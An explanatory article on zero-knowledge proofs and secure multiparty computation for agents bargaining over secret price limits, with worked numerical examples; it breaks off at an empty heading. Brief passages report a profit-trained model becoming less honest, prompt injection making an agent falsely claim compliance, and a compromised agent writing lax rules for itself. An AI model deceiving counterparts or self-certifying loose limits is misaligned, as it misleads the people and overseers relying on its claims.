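# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation for private claims between agents

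## What agents want to prove or compute without revealing

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from inputs that each keeps secret, learning only the result. Both are branches of cryptography that grew out of work in the late 1970s and the 1980s. They serve parties that have to deal with one another without much trust, whether people, firms, or software agents that negotiate, buy and report on someone's behalf.

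Suppose a buyer's agent will pay up to 100 for an item and a seller's agent will accept 80 or more. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between 80 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no sale, so there is a gain of 20 to divide, but neither agent knows this. In the bargaining set-up of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), as here, the two sides have to infer from each other's offers whether an agreeable price exists and how wide the range is. Either agent could settle this by stating its limit, but a buyer that reveals 100 can expect to pay close to 100, and a seller that reveals 80 can expect to get little more than 80.

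Developers already test whether AI agents keep private information to themselves. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark of loyalty in AI agents, includes a used-car sale in which the seller's agent asks for $15,000 and is told not to reveal that the seller would take $12,000. The buyer begins by asking for the lowest price the seller would accept.

Hiding a number may not be enough, because an agent's offers can reveal it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes an agent with a private budget of 3,000 dollars for a health insurance premium. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the insurer from learning the figure directly, but the agent then offers 2,600, 2,850 and 2,950 dollars. Because the increases shrink from 250 to 100, an insurer with some experience can guess that the limit is near 3,000. Rani also trained prediction models on simulated offer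 sequences. The models estimated the hidden limit to within 5 percent of the full range about 82 to 83 percent of the time, compared with roughly 10 percent for always guessing the average. The simulated agents followed a fixed concession formula that ends exactly at their limit, so real haggling probably reveals less.

It is not certain how much an agent loses when its limit leaks. Bargaining theory predicts that a side that knows the other's limit and hides its own will take most of the gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents running on five off-the-shelf language models and found the reverse. When only the seller knew both limits, two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the gain about 70 to 29 in the buyer's favour. The uninformed agents opened with aggressive offers, while the informed ones opened softly and conceded more.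 This is a weakness in how those models bargain, and training can change how a model bargains. When the researchers trained a small model on profit, it struck better deals and became less honest. An agent that publishes its limit therefore risks facing a model trained this way.

### Three different tasks

The buyer and the seller each have a secret, and they want to compute a result from both. People often confuse this task with proving a fact about one's own data or proving that one followed a rule.

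Proving a fact about one's own data can reveal more than that fact. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, point out that a visitor who shows a driving licence to prove they are old enough to enter a venue reveals every detail on the card. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that would hide the rest, but no doorman would accept it. The doorman needs the answer to a predicate, a yes-or-no statement about data, and a reason to believe the answer.

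Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, describes the same problem in a trading firm. One agent prepares an order for a retail client, and a second agent, responsible for risk, must establish that the amount is at most the client's limit. Today the first agent either sends the raw data or asks the second to take its word. Sending the data tells the risk agent more than it needs. Logins control who may communicate and audit logs record what happened, but neither hides the amount. An AI agent's word is less reliable than a careful clerk's, because an attacker can plant instructions in text the agent reads that make it claim compliance, and because language models make mistakes on exact numerical checks. An assurance in ordinary prose also doesn't commit the agent to a precise claim that others could hold it to later. With a proof of the predicate, the risk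 agent learns only that the order is within the limit. Someone other than the prover has to set that limit, because, as Gopalakrishna notes, a compromised agent allowed to write its own predicates would register a very loose one and comply with it.

In that example only one side has a secret, and everyone knows the question in advance. In the sale, both agents have a secret limit. The buyer could prove "my limit is at least 90" and the seller could prove "my limit is at most 90", but someone would first have to propose 90, and each further question would reveal more about the limits. To get a price directly from 100 and 80, the agents need a computation that takes in both numbers without showing either agent the other's.

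A third task is proving that one's conduct followed a stated rule. Suppose the seller's agent announces that it fixed its floor in the morning and will apply it to every bidder all day. A buyer whose bid fails wants to know that the agent used that floor and did not raise it after seeing the bid. The claim is that the refusal came from applying the rule to this bid, which can be true even if the seller chose the rule for bad reasons. Completing one of these tasks does not complete the others. A valid proof that an order is within the client's limit does not show that the agent chose the order as the client instructed, and a correctly computed price does not show that either side gave its true limit.

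### Poker by telephone and the two millionaires

All three tasks appear in one of the puzzles the field grew from. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) took up the computer scientist Robert Floyd's question of whether two people can play a fair game of poker over the telephone without cards. They assumed that either player might cheat. The deal is a joint computation that must give each player a hand the other knows nothing about, with no card in both hands and all possible hands equally likely. During the game, a player must be able to show certain cards while keeping the others secret, which is a claim about the player's own data. At the end, each player must be able to check that the other played fairly.

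Three years later Yao (1982), in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, asked how two millionaires could find out which is richer without learning anything more about each other's wealth. Yao treated this as one case of a general problem, in which any number of people hold private values x₁, x₂, …, xₘ and want to know f(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) for some agreed function f. For the millionaires, f gives 1 if the first fortune is smaller than the second, and 0 otherwise.

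Yao's paper includes a direct precursor of the sale above. Alice is trying to sell Bob a house. Her possible negotiating strategies are A₁ to Aₜ, and his are B₁ to Bᵤ. Their choices, i and j, determine the outcome f(i, j), which is either no deal or a sale at some price. If they can compute f(i, j) without showing i and j, they can negotiate without revealing more about their tactics than the outcome implies. Yao called this oblivious negotiation.

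Yao also saw a problem with leaving all checks until the end. If both sides then open their private calculations, this reveals any cheating but also their secrets. A seller who will meet another buyer next week still needs those secrets kept, so Yao asked for protocols that expose cheating while keeping the values hidden.

### The trusted third party

Each of these problems would be easy to solve with a party that everyone trusted. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1987), in *How to Play Any Mental Game*, describe such a party, P. Every player gives P a secret input, and P runs the agreed computation in private and announces the result. In the sale, the agents would privately tell P their figures, 100 and 80. Suppose they had agreed to the rule that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used in their experiments, where a trade takes place at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's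 ask. P would then announce a sale at 90. P could also look at the client's order and confirm that it is within the limit, or keep a record of the seller's morning floor and compare every refusal with it.

Brokers and escrow agents act as trusted intermediaries, but the intermediary ends up knowing more than anyone else. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. An overseer brought in to prevent the misuse of information could misuse it too, and is even better informed than the parties it oversees, so it needs oversight as well. This is why people look for ways to remove the intermediary or replace it with something else. Trask and colleagues list secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor, among the candidates.

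Cryptographers kept the trusted party P as a standard of comparison. Canetti (2000), in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, sums up the shared idea behind earlier definitions: running a secure protocol should be "just as good" as handing the inputs to a trusted party. The formal definition considers an adversary that controls some of the parties. In the ideal process, which uses P, the adversary can only learn those parties' inputs, change them before they go to P, and see what P sends back to those parties. A protocol is secure if, for every adversary that attacks the real protocol, some adversary in the ideal process brings about essentially the same outputs. An attacker can therefore do essentially no more damage in the real protocol than it could in the ideal process.

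A list of separate requirements, such as secrecy and a correct result, can miss some attacks, though it would be easier to grasp. Suppose the seller's agent cannot read the buyer's encrypted bid of 100 but can transform it into an encrypted ask of 99. The encryption is unbroken and the midpoint rule correctly gives 99.5, yet the seller takes nearly the whole gain. The comparison with P rules this out, because in the ideal process the seller must submit an ask before learning anything about the buyer's bid.

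### Commitments and circuits

Doing without P takes some building blocks. One is a commitment, a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it, which replaces the drawer where P kept the seller's floor. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares it to a note in a padlocked box. The sender writes down a choice, locks the box and gives it to the receiver, but keeps the key. The sender can no longer change the note (binding), and the receiver cannot read it until the sender hands over the key (hiding). A seller's agent that publishes a commitment to 80 cannot later pretend that the floor was 95.

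Commitments also remove the disadvantage of going first. Damgård and Nielsen retell a story by the cryptographer Manuel Blum about a divorcing couple who want to decide who gets the car by tossing a coin over the telephone. Whoever announces first gives the other a chance to win by lying. If Alice sends her choice in a locked box before Bob announces his, neither can adapt their choice to the other's.

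The second building block is the circuit, which breaks a computation into elementary steps. These are either additions and multiplications of numbers or logic gates, such as AND and OR, that act on single bits. The midpoint of a bid and an ask takes one addition and one multiplication by a half. Logic gates can compare a bid of 100 with an ask of 80 by using their binary forms, 1100100 and 1010000, and finding the first place from the left where they differ. That is the second place, where the bid has a 1 and the ask has a 0, so the bid is higher. Circuits suit this work because a method that can carry out each kind of step on hidden data can carry out any computation made of those steps. The sequence of steps is also the same whatever the inputs are, so it reveals nothing about them.

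### How badly the parties may behave

Whether a protocol is as good as P depends on how its designer expects the participants to behave. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should. Goldreich and colleagues, who call them passive adversaries, give the example of someone in an election who accepts the majority's decision and doesn't tamper with the count, but wants to find out who voted for whom. Malicious parties may deviate from the protocol in any way they like. For example, a buyer's agent might send malformed messages, hoping to learn the seller's minimum price from the replies. Protection against semi-honest parties may be enough between departments of one firm that mostly fear accidental leaks, but two strangers haggling over a price have less reason to settle for it.

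Security also depends on how many parties cheat. An honest majority means that an adversary controls fewer than half of the parties at any time, as when three firms run a computation and at most one cheats. The buyer and the seller cannot rely on an honest majority by themselves, since one cheat is already half of the group. Canetti remarks that the definition of security has to be weaker in such cases, because nothing can stop a malicious party from breaking off the computation. The two agents can accept the weaker security, or they can bring in outsiders and trust that most of the larger group is honest.

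### What a perfect third party would still allow

P computes correctly and keeps the inputs private, but it accepts whatever inputs it is given. If the buyer reports 85 instead of 100, the midpoint falls from 90 to 82.5, and a protocol exactly as good as P will also produce 82.5. Yao observed that no protocol can stop a participant from acting as if it had a different value.

P's answer can also reveal the inputs. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a sum, from which every player can subtract its own number to learn the total of the others. With only two players, that total is the other player's secret. Similarly, under the midpoint rule, a buyer who reported 100 and hears 90 can work out that the seller reported 2 × 90 − 100 = 80. In the terms of Trask and colleagues, P provides input privacy, because the players' numbers stay hidden while P works on them, but not output privacy,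 which would prevent the recipient of an answer from inferring the inputs.

The remedy is to choose a different question. If P announced only whether a deal is possible, the buyer would learn only that the seller's floor is at most 100. But this limit holds only if the buyer asks once. A buyer who could ask again with 90, 85 and 79 would get yes, yes and no, and would know that the floor is above 79 and at most 85.

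## How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the trusted party P when only one side has a secret and the other side needs to check a claim about it. Mathematical evidence can reveal more than the claim requires, as the driving licence did. For example, showing someone a route that passes through every town on a map exactly once proves that such a route exists, but also reveals the route.

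Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, got around this by letting a proof be a conversation. They observed that a proof in a book has to answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer who explains it in class can wait for the questions. Their verifier asks questions that depend on its own coin tosses, and in exchange it accepts a very small chance of error.

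### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system for statements of length n is complete if, whenever the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ, for every fixed k once n is large enough. It is sound if, whenever the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/nᵏ, again for every fixed k and large enough n, whatever program the prover runs. Cryptographers call a probability that shrinks this fast negligible. The verifier has to trust only that its own coin tosses are random, and does not have to trust the prover or know how the prover works.

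Zero knowledge is harder to define, because the definition has to rule out every kind of leak, including ones nobody has thought of. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a reporter who wonders whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out the same conversations alone, with the same probabilities as in a real call, the call would be pointless. Similarly, a proof is zero-knowledge if, for each efficient verifier, there is an efficient program, the simulator, that can imitate the conversation when given the true statement but not the witness. The imitation must be good enough that no efficient test can tell the simulator's output from the record of a real conversation. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.) The verifier then can't work out anything from a real record that it couldn't have worked out from one it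 made alone.

The definition covers every efficient verifier because verifiers can cheat too. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) show this in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* with a proof that a number y is not a square modulo N, meaning that no square number leaves the same remainder as y when divided by N. The verifier sends a list of numbers, some of them random squares and the others y times a random square, and the prover says which are which. If y is not a square, the prover can tell them apart. If y is a square, every number on the list is a random square, so the prover has to guess. An honest verifier already knows the answers, so it learns nothing from them. A dishonest one could put 42 on the list and find out whether 42 is a square modulo N, and there is no known way to compute that quickly without the factors of N. The proof is therefore sound but may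 not be zero-knowledge, and Goldwasser and colleagues had to build a more elaborate one.

### The three-colouring proof

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), found a proof that works for an enormous class of statements. It starts from a puzzle about a graph, which is a set of dots with lines between some of them. The prover claims that one can colour every dot red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Checking a finished colouring is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to find one for every large graph that has one. The prover has a colouring and wants to keep it secret. Each round has four steps:

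1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, for example by turning red into blue, blue into green and green into red. It writes each dot's new colour on a note and locks the note in a box that bears the dot's number.
2. The verifier picks one line at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that line.
4. The verifier opens them and rejects the proof if the colours match.

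On a computer, commitments take the place of the boxes.

If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one line has a fault at its ends, whatever the prover puts in the boxes. With m lines, the verifier finds a fault with probability at least 1/m per round, so a cheating prover passes all k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. For a graph with 100 lines, this limit is 99 percent after one round, 0.7 percent after 500 and about one in a million after 1,375. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds, which reduces the limit to about e⁻ᵐ, or less than 10⁻⁴³ for 100 lines.

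The verifier sees two different random colours in each round. It cannot combine what it sees across rounds, because the prover reshuffles the colours each time, so red in one round is unrelated to red in the next. Without the shuffle, the verifier would soon learn the whole colouring.

A simulator can produce the same record without knowing any colouring. It guesses which line the verifier will pick, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends and fills the other boxes with a meaningless value. Then it runs the verifier's program. If the program picks the guessed line, the simulator opens the two boxes and adds the round to the record. Otherwise it discards the attempt, rewinds the program to the start of the round and tries again. Each round takes about m attempts on average. Nobody can tell the resulting record from a real one without seeing into the closed boxes.

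This does not help a cheating prover, which cannot rewind a real verifier and gets one attempt at each question. But it means the record convinces only the verifier that asked the questions. A colleague shown the record could not rule out that the verifier had made it up.

The puzzle matters because many other statements can be translated into it. The class NP contains the statements whose truth anyone can check quickly with the help of a witness. Three-colouring is NP-complete, meaning that a mechanical procedure can turn any NP statement into a graph that has a valid colouring exactly when the statement is true. The standard procedures also turn a witness into a colouring, so a prover that holds the witness needs only ordinary computing power. Goldreich and colleagues therefore established that every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof, provided secure encryption exists. For example,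 "This commitment contains an amount of at most 100" is an NP statement, because the amount and the key to the commitment form a witness. A prover and a verifier could translate it into a graph and play the colouring game, but this would be a very slow way to check a spending limit, since the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of lines.

### Proving that one knows a secret

Sometimes the verifier already knows that a witness exists, and the prover must show that it has the witness. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 run through 11 different values and then repeat. For any y among those values, some x satisfies 2ˣ = y (mod 23), so the verifier learns nothing from a proof that x exists. But if y is an agent's public key and x is its private key, a prover can show that it is that agent by proving that it knows x. Finding x from y, called the discrete logarithm problem,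 is easy with 11 candidates, but no known method makes it practical for today's computers in the very large groups of numbers that real systems use.

Cryptographers say that a prover knows a witness if an efficient program, called an extractor, can get the witness out of the prover. *Prezta* (2026), a paper on proving that a system made an access decision correctly, requires an extractor for every efficient prover. Whenever the verifier accepts, the extractor must output a valid witness, except with negligible probability.

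Schnorr's *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (1991) described a proof of knowledge that the weak processors on these cards can run. Gopalakrishna works through it with small numbers. The secret is x = 7, and the public key is y = 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

1. The prover picks a random number w = 3 and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge e = 5.
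3. The prover sends z = w + ex = 3 + 35 = 38. Because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, it can reduce this modulo 11, to 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ equals a × yᵉ modulo 23. On the left, 2⁵ = 32 leaves 9. On the right, 13⁵ leaves 4, and 8 × 4 = 32 also leaves 9.

The random w masks x in the answer. But suppose an extractor could rewind the prover to the moment after it sent a = 8 and give it the challenge 2 instead. The prover would answer 3 + 14 = 17, or 6 modulo 11. The answers 5 and 6 differ by −1 and the challenges differ by 3, so 3x = −1 modulo 11, and the extractor learns that x = 7. Any prover that can answer two challenges for the same a therefore has the secret. A prover without it can prepare for only one challenge, so it succeeds one time in 11 here, and one time in 2⁷² with the 72-bit challenges that Schnorr recommended for signatures. For the same reason, a prover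 that uses the same w for two different challenges reveals its key.

Anyone can also fake a record by working backwards. Someone who doesn't know 7 can choose e = 6 and z = 4 first, then solve the equation for a, which gives 18. The numbers 18, 6 and 4 pass the check. This simulates a verifier that picks its challenge at random. Schnorr acknowledged that the protocol is not zero-knowledge against a verifier that chooses e after seeing a, because that choice might produce a record that nobody could have made alone. An earlier protocol by Chaum, Evertse and van de Graaf avoids the problem by running many short rounds one after another.

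### Removing the conversation

An agent that sends a proof to many recipients, or files it in an audit log, cannot exchange messages with every reader. In 1986, Fiat and Shamir removed the need for this exchange by having the prover compute its own challenge with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The prover picks a, takes the hash of a and the statement as e, and computes z as before. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the equation. The prover still has to fix a before it learns e, so it cannot choose a to fit a known e. The security argument treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which is an idealisation.

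A cheating prover can now hash one value of a after another in private until it gets the one challenge it has prepared for, which takes about 11 attempts in the small example. Non-interactive proofs therefore need a much larger set of possible challenges than interactive ones do.

The hash must also include y. Otherwise, a cheat could pick a at random, compute e, choose any z and solve for a y that fits, without knowing the x behind it. Gopalakrishna's system also hashes a one-time number for the request, the order reference, the version of the rule and the identities of both agents. A proof for one order is therefore useless for another, and when Gopalakrishna replayed proofs in a different context, they all failed. If the prover includes a message in the hash, the result is a digital signature, which shows that someone who knows the private key approved that message. Unlike the record of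 a conversation, the signature convinces anyone who checks it.

### Proving that a number is within a limit

The trading agent from the previous section has to show that an amount v is at most a limit, and knowing a key is not enough for that. It first commits to v using a method that Pedersen published in 1992. In the group of numbers above, the commitment is C = 2ᵛ × 3ʳ modulo 23, where r is a random number that the agent keeps secret. With v = 4 and r = 2, this is 16 × 9 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23. But 2⁷ × 3³ is also 6 modulo 23, so the same commitment could contain 7. Every possible v has some r that gives this commitment, so nobody can learn anything about v from it, even with unlimited computing power.

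The agent could cheat if it found the second r, but in a realistic group it would first need to know which power of 2 equals 3, which is another discrete logarithm. Pedersen commitments therefore hide the value perfectly, but they are binding only if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, as people believe they are.

Multiplying two of these commitments adds the values inside them. With base numbers g and h in place of 2 and 3, a verifier that knows C and a public limit of 100 can compute g¹⁰⁰ / C, a commitment to 100 − v, without learning v. If the agent can show that both v and 100 − v are at least 0, v lies between 0 and 100.

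Exponents wrap around, so negative numbers look like large positive ones. If the powers repeat every q steps, −10 is the same exponent as q − 10. In real systems q has about 250 binary digits, so the agent can show that a number is not negative by proving that it is short. An amount of 90 leaves 10, and both fit into seven binary digits, as 1011010 and 0001010. An amount of 110 would leave −10, which wraps around to a number about 250 binary digits long. The agent must also prove that v itself is short, because otherwise an amount of −5 would pass.

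To show that a number has seven binary digits, the agent commits to each digit separately. It chooses the random numbers so that the digit commitments, combined with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, give the commitment to the whole number. It then has to prove that each digit is 0 or 1. A commitment to 0 has the form hʳ, and a commitment to 1 has the form g × hʳ. For each digit commitment C, the agent must therefore show that it knows an r for which either C = hʳ or C / g = hʳ. A Schnorr proof can establish either claim, and the agent can prove one of them.

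The agent fakes the record for the other half, which is false, by picking a challenge and an answer and working backwards to the opening message. It starts the true half honestly, hashes both opening messages to get e, and answers the true half using e minus the invented challenge as the challenge. The verifier checks both records and that the two challenges add up to e. The agent could freely choose only one challenge, so one half must be real, but the verifier can't tell which. When Gopalakrishna tried 2,000 times to pass off a 2 as a binary digit, the verifier rejected every attempt. This tests the code, but the security comes from the argument about the challenges.

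The claim "My offer is within my authorised limit" takes the same form with the roles reversed. In a negotiation, the offer is public, say 90, and the limit of 100 is secret. The buyer commits to the limit and signs the commitment when it instructs its agent. The seller divides that commitment by g⁹⁰ to get a commitment to the limit minus 90, and the agent proves that this difference is short and so not negative. The seller learns that the agent may pay 90, but not how much more it could pay. The proof applies only to the committed number and doesn't show that this number is the true limit.

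A proof made digit by digit gets long. Gopalakrishna's proof takes 28.3 kilobytes for a 32-digit number. Bulletproofs, a method from 2018, proves the same fact in 608 bytes because the proof's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits.

### What a SNARK adds

A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) gives a short proof for any computation written as a circuit. It is called an argument because soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. A SNARK that also hides the witness is called a zkSNARK.

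*Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that lets self-driving cars prove facts about what they detect, describes the steps for a popular zkSNARK called Groth16. The developer writes the computation as a circuit and turns it into a set of equations with one multiplication each. For instance, "b is 0 or 1" becomes b × b = b. The values that satisfy all the equations make up the witness. The next step combines the equations into polynomials, so that all the equations hold exactly when a single identity between polynomials holds. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the identity is false, a check at one random point, out of more than 2²⁵⁰, will almost certainly expose it. This one check replaces a check of every equation. A Groth16 proof is about 128 bytes long, and neither its size nor the time to verify it grows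 with the computation.

The prover must not know the random point, because it could then construct polynomials that agree only there. Someone therefore has to choose the point in advance, publish parameters that depend on it and destroy the original. This is called a trusted setup, and anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) explains that Groth16 needs a new setup for every circuit, while PLONK needs only one for all circuits. Because someone still has to destroy a secret once, *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) is more accurate in classing PLONK as trusted than Hasan and colleagues are in listing it among the systems that avoid a trusted setup.

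Many people can share the setup. *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (2026) describes the Powers of Tau ceremony, in which each participant mixes in its own random secret. The result is safe if at least one participant behaves honestly and discards its secret. A buyer's agent would be unwise to accept proofs that rely on a setup run by the seller alone, but if the buyer took part and deleted its own secret, it would not have to trust anyone else.

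Transparent systems avoid the problem by using public randomness, so there is no secret to destroy. Bulletproofs and the STARK family are both transparent, but their proofs are longer and slower to verify. According to *PAC to the Future* (2026), a non-interactive zero-knowledge STARK also counts as a zkSNARK. Several zero-knowledge virtual machines are based on STARKs. These machines let developers write an ordinary program instead of a circuit and then prove that it ran correctly.

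A proof of this kind covers the program as its developers wrote it, including any mistakes. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), Google researchers said they had a quantum circuit for point addition, a basic step in attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, that needs at most 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits. They kept the circuit secret and published its hash with a Groth16 proof of knowledge showing that it works on 9,024 test inputs. The inputs came from the circuit's hash so that, as with Fiat–Shamir, the researchers could not pick convenient ones.

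Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof of an even better result in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The firm had exploited bugs in Google's program and did not have a better circuit. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* (2026) that the flawed version could even "prove" that the attack needs none of the logic gates it requires. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims stand.

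Those claims also matter for the proofs in this section, because Schnorr proofs and Pedersen commitments usually rely on elliptic curves. A prover with a large enough quantum computer could change the values in its commitments and prove false statements, although old Pedersen commitments would still hide their values. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits.

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a similar bug in OpenVM, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. A library accepted a value from the prover without a necessary check, so a malicious prover could get false equations accepted, of a type that many cryptographic programs depend on. The proof system was sound, and only programs that used the library were at risk. An AI auditing tool found the bug, and OpenVM has fixed it.

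### Which claims fit a circuit

A circuit can check a claim if people can agree on an exact calculation with a yes-or-no result. Examples are thresholds, as in the range proof, and membership of a short list, since v is one of 3, 8 and 15 exactly when (v − 3)(v − 8)(v − 15) = 0. For long lists, a circuit can check a chain of hashes that leads from the entry to one published value. If a and b are claims with value 1 for true and 0 for false, "a and b" is a × b, "not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b" is a + b − ab. A circuit can also verify a digital signature, so an agent could prove "my bank signed a statement of my balance, and the balance is at least 90" without showing the statement. To handle decimals, Hasan and colleagues multiply them by a fixed factor and round, so that 0.75 becomes 75.

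Some claims cannot be written as a formula. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client, on which two compliance officers may disagree. A firm can instead prove that the message passes a rule, such as "the product's risk score is no higher than the client's", but an inappropriate message might also pass. When a language model makes the judgement, Gopalakrishna's system can record the model's input and output, but it cannot prove that the judgement was right.

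The claim "I am negotiating in good faith" is even harder to prove, because it concerns a motive, and no data could serve as a witness for a motive. A seller's agent can prove "I have not offered anyone else a lower price" only about a particular record of offers, and a circuit cannot check whether that record is complete.

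## How several parties compute on secret inputs

A zero-knowledge proof needs a prover that knows the whole witness. If two agents want to check whether a buyer's limit of 100 is at least a seller's floor of 80, neither can be the prover, because each knows only one of the numbers. Secure multiparty computation can answer such questions, usually with one of two designs. Either the parties split every number into random pieces and compute on the pieces, or one party encrypts a circuit and another runs it without seeing the values inside. Both designs are easiest to explain with semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol.

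### Adding and multiplying in pieces

Suppose three firms hold the numbers 12, 7 and 20 and want to know the total. They calculate modulo the prime 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Firm 1 picks two random numbers between 0 and 100, say 45 and 80, and then chooses 89 as the third, because 45 + 80 + 89 = 214, which leaves a remainder of 12. It keeps 45, sends 80 to Firm 2 and 89 to Firm 3. This is called secret sharing, and the pieces are called shares. The other firms share their numbers in the same way.

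| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 12 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 12 |
| Shares of 7 | 30 | 50 | 28 | 7 |
| Shares of 20 | 91 | 3 | 27 | 20 |
| Column total | 65 | 32 | 43 | 39 |

Each firm adds up its column and announces the result, and the three results give the total, 39. The shares themselves reveal nothing about the secrets. Firms 2 and 3 together know two of Firm 1's shares, 80 and 89, but Firm 1's secret could still be any number from 0 to 100, depending on the share it kept.

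Multiplication is harder because it requires multiplying shares that different firms hold. To multiply 12 by 7, for example, the firms would need products such as 45 × 50. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes a solution that Donald Beaver published in 1992. Before the computation, the firms prepare shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. Suppose a = 5, b = 3 and c = 15, though no firm knows these values.

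1. Each firm subtracts its share of a from its share of 12 and announces the difference. The differences add up to 12 − 5 = 7.
2. The firms do the same with b and the other secret, and get 7 − 3 = 4.
3. The product they want is (7 + a)(4 + b) = 28 + 7b + 4a + c. Each firm therefore adds 7 times its share of b, 4 times its share of a and its share of c. One firm also adds 28. The results are shares of 84, which is 12 × 7.

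The firms can safely announce the 7 in the first step because a was equally likely to be any of the 101 possible numbers. But they need a new triple for each multiplication. If they used the same a to mask two secrets, anyone could subtract one announced number from the other and learn the difference between the secrets. With addition and multiplication, the firms can evaluate any circuit.

### Encrypting a circuit

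Yao, who posed the problem of the two millionaires, described the other design, now called a garbled circuit, in a 1986 talk. *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction* (Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen, 2009) gives a problem that a single AND gate can solve. Two parties want to know whether both are willing to cooperate, but an unwilling party should not learn the other's answer.

The seller's agent prepares the gate. It picks two random keys for its own answer, S₀ for no and S₁ for yes. It also picks B₀ and B₁ for the buyer's answer, and R₀ and R₁ for the result. It then encrypts the gate's truth table, which lists the result for every combination of answers:

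| Seller | Buyer | Both willing? | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | R₀, locked with S₀ and B₀ |
| no | yes | no | R₀, locked with S₀ and B₁ |
| yes | no | no | R₀, locked with S₁ and B₀ |
| yes | yes | yes | R₁, locked with S₁ and B₁ |

The seller shuffles the four encrypted entries and sends them without the other columns. If it is willing, it also sends S₁, which looks like any other random key. The buyer now needs B₀ or B₁. It can't ask for one by name without revealing its answer, and the seller can't send both, because the buyer could then test both answers.

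Oblivious transfer solves this. It lets a receiver get one of two messages without the sender learning which one. Evans and colleagues give a simple version based on public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can open it:

1. The buyer makes one public key with its private key, and picks another public key at random without knowing its private key.
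2. It sends both public keys. If it wants B₁, it puts the key it can use second. If it wants B₀, it puts that key first.
3. The seller encrypts B₀ with the first public key and B₁ with the second, and sends both.
4. The buyer can open only the one it chose. The seller saw two public keys that look alike, so it doesn't know which that was.

With S₁ and B₁, the buyer can open exactly one entry of the table. Random marks on the keys show it which entry to try without revealing what the keys stand for. The buyer finds R₁ in that entry and uses a list from the seller to look up its meaning, which is yes.

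In a larger circuit, each gate's output key is an input key for the next gate. The seller tells the buyer which values the final keys stand for, but not the others, so the buyer never learns the values in between.

### Is the buyer's limit at least the seller's floor?

To compare 100 with 80, the agents use the binary forms 1100100 and 1010000. The circuit works through the digits from right to left with a running answer that starts at yes. If the two digits are equal, the answer stays the same. If they differ, the answer becomes yes when the buyer has the 1 and no when the seller has it. Here the answer is yes for the first four digits, changes to no at the fifth and returns to yes at the sixth. The seventh digits are equal, so the final answer is yes.

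If b and s are the digits, r is the running answer and ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1", the new answer is b ⊕ ((b ⊕ r) AND (s ⊕ r)). Each digit therefore needs one AND gate, and a refinement of garbled circuits handles the ⊕ gates without encrypted tables. The seller sends seven encrypted tables and the keys for the digits of 80. The buyer gets the keys for the digits of 100 through seven oblivious transfers, runs the circuit and tells the seller the result. The buyer learns that the floor is at most 100, and the seller learns that the limit is at least 80.

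The agents could also run this circuit on shares. Modulo 2, ⊕ is addition, which each agent can do alone on its own shares, and AND is multiplication, which requires them to communicate. At an AND gate, the buyer holds one share of each of the two input bits, so its shares have four possible combinations. The seller computes the correct result for each combination, masks all four with the same random bit, and uses oblivious transfer to let the buyer get the one that matches its shares. The random bit becomes the seller's share of the result. This method needs a new exchange of messages for every layer of AND gates, while a garbled circuit needs only a few exchanges however many layers it has.

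### Making malicious parties follow the protocol

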